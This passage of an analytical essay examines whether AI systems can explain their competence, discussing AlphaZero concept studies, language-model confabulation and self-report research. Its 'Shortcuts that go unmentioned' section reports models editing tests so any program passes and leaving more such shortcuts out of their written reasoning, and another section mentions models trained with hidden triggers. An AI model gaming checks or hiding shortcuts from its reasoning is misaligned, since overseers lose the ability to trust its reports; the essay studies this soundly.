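Kulveit agrees that society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and objects mainly to making it a strict rule for everyone. Such a rule could do harm. A hospital that ignored the nurse unless she could cite an abnormal reading would lose her warnings about patients whose readings are still normal, whom its instruments cannot flag. It would do better to ask her for a reason, write down whatever she can say, and send the doctor anyway.

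The demand for explanation is weakest in private life. Bernard Williams, whom Cueni and Queloz quote, thought that a worthwhile life requires people to "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". A man who cannot say why he loves his wife does not owe anyone an explanation, but if he leaves her, she can reasonably expect him to try to explain why.

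## What follows for AI systems whose competence is not held in words?

People who act well can usually explain some of why they act as they do, even if they leave a lot out. Some AI systems cannot give any explanation. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, outputs only moves. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will immediately explain any choice, but the explanation may not match what produced the choice.

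AlphaZero is closer to the composer-picker, because the ability to speak would let it announce its moves but not explain them. A language model is more like the cyclist, who talks fluently about steering but describes it incorrectly. Neither system is much like the paralysed woman, who could state her reasons if her speech came back.

### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many close matches between the concepts human players use and what the network represents. So people already have words for part of what guides its moves.

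Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the part of AlphaZero's knowledge that people have no words for. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its internal state is a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as another list, *v*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, *v*·*z*, for how strongly the concept is present. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one it had considered, then searched for a *v* that scored higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse one. They also kept most of the entries in *v* at zero so that it would pick out one idea rather than a mixture.

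They discarded most of the concepts they found this way. To test a concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept mattered, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did.

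Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first looked for the best move in positions covering three or four concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, with the continuations it had calculated, and finally they tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
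|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated moves by AlphaZero. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the players may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. The researchers did make this comparison with an early version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that illustrated a concept. So the evidence that examples taught the specific concepts is stronger for the machine than for the grandmasters.

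In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still have the better game. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing.

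So we can explain this move in ordinary chess terms. It is much harder to say what the move has in common with the other examples of the same concept, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture it. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two.

AlphaZero's reasons therefore seem to pass the weakest test of communicability, which a reason passes if someone can convey it by any means, including demonstration. Chess is an easier case than countersteering, because the moves that follow show the learner what a move achieves. After seeing AlphaZero's solution to another puzzle, a grandmaster explained that the queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared an attack. The composer-picker cannot teach the pianist this way, because playing the rest of the sonata does not prove that he chose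 the right bar.

### The reverse of the craftsman

Chacón Sartori (2026) calls language models the "anti-craftsman" in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. A master carpenter acts from experience that she cannot put into words. A language model can always produce the words, but according to Chacón Sartori they are not properly connected to what it does.

The evidence comes from two experiments, mainly with the model Claude Opus 4.5. In one, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 instructions for the compiler, the software that translates a program for the processor. It saw only rough measurements of the processor's activity. Its choices helped 72% of the time, but its explanations of why they would help matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For example, it tried to make one program process several numbers at once so that the processor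 would fetch data from slower memory less often. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of these fetches stayed close to 22.2%.

In the other experiment, the model adjusted the settings for training a small image-recognition network, with direct feedback on how the training was going. Here 90% of its explanations were right, but only 60% of its choices helped. At one point it correctly diagnosed that a new training method was making the network unstable and responded by limiting the size of the network's updates, but the error then rose by half.

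Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions are not based on its explanations. But the first experiment compared the explanations with what happened in the processor, not with what led the model to choose. If the model chose an instruction because it predicted fewer slow fetches, and gave that as its explanation, it stated its operative reason correctly, as Othello does, but was wrong about the processor. To find out whether it chose for that reason, someone would have to give it measurements with hardly any slow fetches and see whether it made the same choice.

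The second experiment is even weaker evidence. Limiting the size of updates is a standard remedy for this kind of instability, so the model's action seems to have followed from its diagnosis. When a doctor's treatment fails, we don't infer that she ignored her diagnosis. Chacón Sartori replies that a doctor knows when she has no good treatment, whereas the model recommends everything with equal confidence. Such overconfidence is a fault, but it is different from confabulation.

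The totals also don't show how often a wrong explanation accompanied a successful choice. In the first experiment, it could have been anywhere from 31% to 59% of the time. Nor can we tell from the totals whether choices with correct explanations succeeded more often, as they should if explanations guide choices. The mismatch may not be a fixed feature of language models. When Chacón Sartori used versions that reason for longer, the mismatch fell from 50% of cases to 20%, although the programs ran no faster.

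Research that looks inside a model provides better evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the fact that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

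Here the explanation is about the model's own processing, and it does not match what the researchers found. Calling it confabulation would also imply that the model was sincere, and it is unclear whether a language model can be. But it is certainly closer to confabulation than to being unable to give an explanation. The mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition from texts by people who carry the 1, but learned to add by getting sums right. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method.

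The explanation is still useful, because carrying the 1 is a good way to check that 95 is correct. But the question was how the model reached that answer, and the explanation gives a reason to believe it instead.

### What models can report about themselves

Despite the arithmetic example, language models can have some idea of what guides them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of choosing riskier options, without any text that described this behaviour. When they asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself in words such as "bold". Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure.

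The researchers had less success with hidden triggers. They trained some models to behave differently only when the prompt contained a particular cue. These models could sometimes report having a trigger but usually could not identify it.

Plunkett and colleagues tested models' self-knowledge more precisely in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained models to make choices according to randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light should matter compared with quiet surroundings when choosing a flat. The training examples showed only choices, but the models could then report the weights with some accuracy. They could not have guessed the weights from what people usually want in a flat, because the weights were random. Practice at reporting made their reports more accurate, even about choices that the practice had not covered.

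The people who chose between rental homes also knew more about how much weight they gave each feature than about their method, and the model that added 36 and 59 was wrong about its method. So a model may be reliable about what it favours but not about how it arrives at an answer. The label "anti-craftsman" fits some of a model's explanations but is wrong as a general description.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

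Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems better than asking for an explanation afterwards, because people can read the considerations as they come up, but it helps only if the text includes the important ones.

During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that any program passes it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

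Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the beginning and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts became 26% more common, it took 126 in a similar batch at the end and mentioned about 80. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would think shortcuts had become slightly rarer, although the number of unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 11 to about 46.

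The model could evidently still mention shortcuts, since it mentioned most of them. It was not necessarily hiding the others on purpose, because a penalty can make certain words less likely without making a model try to conceal anything. Either way, the reader does not learn about the shortcuts it left out. This was one small run, separate from any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. It is still a good reason not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, as Google also concludes, because punishing unwelcome reasons makes them less frequent whether or not behaviour improves.

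### Tacit knowledge that a model can state

Someone who finds a rule at work inside a language model may want to say that the model knows the rule. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in…" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to…" with "Paris". It may have memorised each sentence separately, or a single internal mechanism may produce both answers. Davies attributes tacit knowledge only in the second case, and only if the network's inputs and outputs mean something and all the inputs about the tower share a feature that triggers the common mechanism.

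Davies thought that neural networks would fail the last condition, because they represent the same word slightly differently in different contexts. Budding replies that the representations need not be identical. Language models represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, and this may be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

The main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. They made the change using one sentence, but the model's answers to paraphrases changed too, while most unrelated facts stayed the same. The model also described walking to the tower past the other city's landmarks. These results are hard to explain if the model had memorised each sentence separately. Meng and colleagues may not have found where the model stores the fact, however, because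 Hase and colleagues later got similar results by editing other parts of the model. Budding accepts this and suggests that the mechanism may be spread over several layers.

The argument is reasonable, but "tacit" is a misleading word for its conclusion. Polanyi calls knowledge tacit when the person who has it cannot put it into words, and the model can say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Budding calls this knowledge tacit because an engineer cannot simply read it off the network. By that standard, most of what people can say would also be tacit, since no surgeon can read the location of the Eiffel Tower off a brain.

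The pathway for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is a better example. Anthropic's researchers found that it was also active when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared. So one mechanism handles many different sums, as Davies requires, and the model's explanation of how it adds omits it. Budding deliberately sets aside the question of whether this counts as *knowledge*. It would be a stronger candidate if the mechanism also passed Evans's test by combining with the model's other information in many different projects.

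### Whether anyone could write the abilities down

Anthropic's researchers could at least describe how their model adds. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that nobody could do this for the abilities that matter most. In the 1980s, engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into "if this, then that" rules for a computer to follow. These "expert systems" worked in some narrow fields, but language models can do far more. The argument runs roughly as follows:

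1. Suppose that a set of human-readable rules completely described what a language model does.
2. This set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and a language model's valuable abilities are the ones that rules cannot capture.

The third step is true of the expert systems that people built. But the argument works only if it is true of every possible set of readable rules, including sets billions of lines long. A language model's parameters, together with the instructions for multiplying and adding them, amount to a complete set of exact rules. A patient person could read and carry out any one of them, though nobody could understand the model that way. The argument therefore shows at most that no reasonably *short* set of rules describes everything a language model does.

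The last step also goes too far. Even if nobody can describe everything a model does, people may still be able to describe many of the valuable things it does. Addition is valuable, and so was AlphaZero's bishop move, which made sense once someone explained the pawn.

Cheng has a deeper reason for thinking that skill can't be put into words. Cook Ding, a character in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, carves oxen with great ease. The right angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has just pushed. Cheng argues that because these quantities all vary continuously and depend on one another, no number of separate words and rules could capture the skill.

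But equations often describe quantities of this kind. Polanyi's rule for steering a leaning bicycle, for example, covers every speed and angle, though it doesn't help a learner. Cheng has shown why a description may not *teach* a skill, which is a weaker claim than that no description exists.

Cook Ding is also an odd example of someone who cannot explain himself, because he does give an explanation. In the *Zhuangzi*, he tells his lord that he no longer looks at the ox with his eyes and guides the blade through the gaps between the joints, which is why the same knife has lasted him nineteen years. The explanation delights his lord, but it presumably did not give him the cook's skill.

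Expert systems do support the more modest conclusion that experts leave out a lot when they state their rules in interviews. Researchers can try to measure how much they leave out.

### Preferences that a list of criteria misses

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, made such a measurement for judgements of quality. They collected 2.8 million texts, including jokes, short stories, patents and answers to mathematical questions, along with 317 million judgements such as votes, prizes and decisions to publish. They built three kinds of model to predict which texts people had preferred. The first used only checks that a program can carry out, such as whether new code passes its tests. The second also used criteria stated in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, which a language model applied. The third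 also learned directly from the texts and the judgements.

Spangher and colleagues scored each model by how often it ranked a text people preferred above one they did not, so guessing would score 50%. For Reddit stories, the model with written criteria scored 66.5%, and the one that also learned from the judgements scored 79.2%. The first model's gain over guessing was 16.5 percentage points, about 57% of the second model's 29.2-point gain. They call the difference between the two scores the "articulability gap".

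In every field, the written criteria missed some of what the fuller model could predict. The gaps were largest in creative writing and academic peer review, at more than a third, and were up to 26% in mathematics. The popularity of jokes was surprisingly easy to explain in words, with criteria such as misdirection capturing about 85% of it. When the two models disagreed about which scientific paper would be cited more, the one that had learned from the judgements was right 4.4 times as often as the other.

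The gap is unlikely to be just the result of the researchers listing too few criteria. Going from eight criteria to 144 raised the score for Reddit stories from 60.7% to only 66.5%, and they estimate that an endless search would reach just 66.8%. They also estimate that a perfect judge applying the same criteria would add at most about three points. Someone may still think of a criterion that no search would find.

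The fuller model somewhat resembles the composer-picker, since it picks stories that people like and no list of criteria fully accounts for its choices. But people may be able to say what the list leaves out. Two people who compared texts with large and small gaps often noticed that the large-gap texts were clear, had a twist or did something new, though they found it hard to describe these qualities further. The composer-picker cannot say even this much, but knowing that a story has a good twist does not help much with writing one.

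Many of the judgements also come from crowds. A crowd has no operative reason of its own to report, even though each reader who votes for a story may be able to say exactly why. Spangher and colleagues found that gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, and they connect this with Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. The connection is possible, but a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks does not establish it, and they do not claim that the gaps are tacit knowledge.

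They are less careful about the consequences. They suggest that an AI system will stop reflecting unstated preferences if its training rewards only what people can state. This is plausible, but they did not train a system on the criteria to see how its writing changed. In their test, two models ranked the same machine-written texts and disagreed about which were best, and no people judged those texts.

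They also suggest that AI may never surpass people at tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as creative writing. Their results do not support this. They could measure the gap only because a machine had learned to predict preferences that the written criteria missed. Anything that only people can learn to recognise would not show up in the gap.
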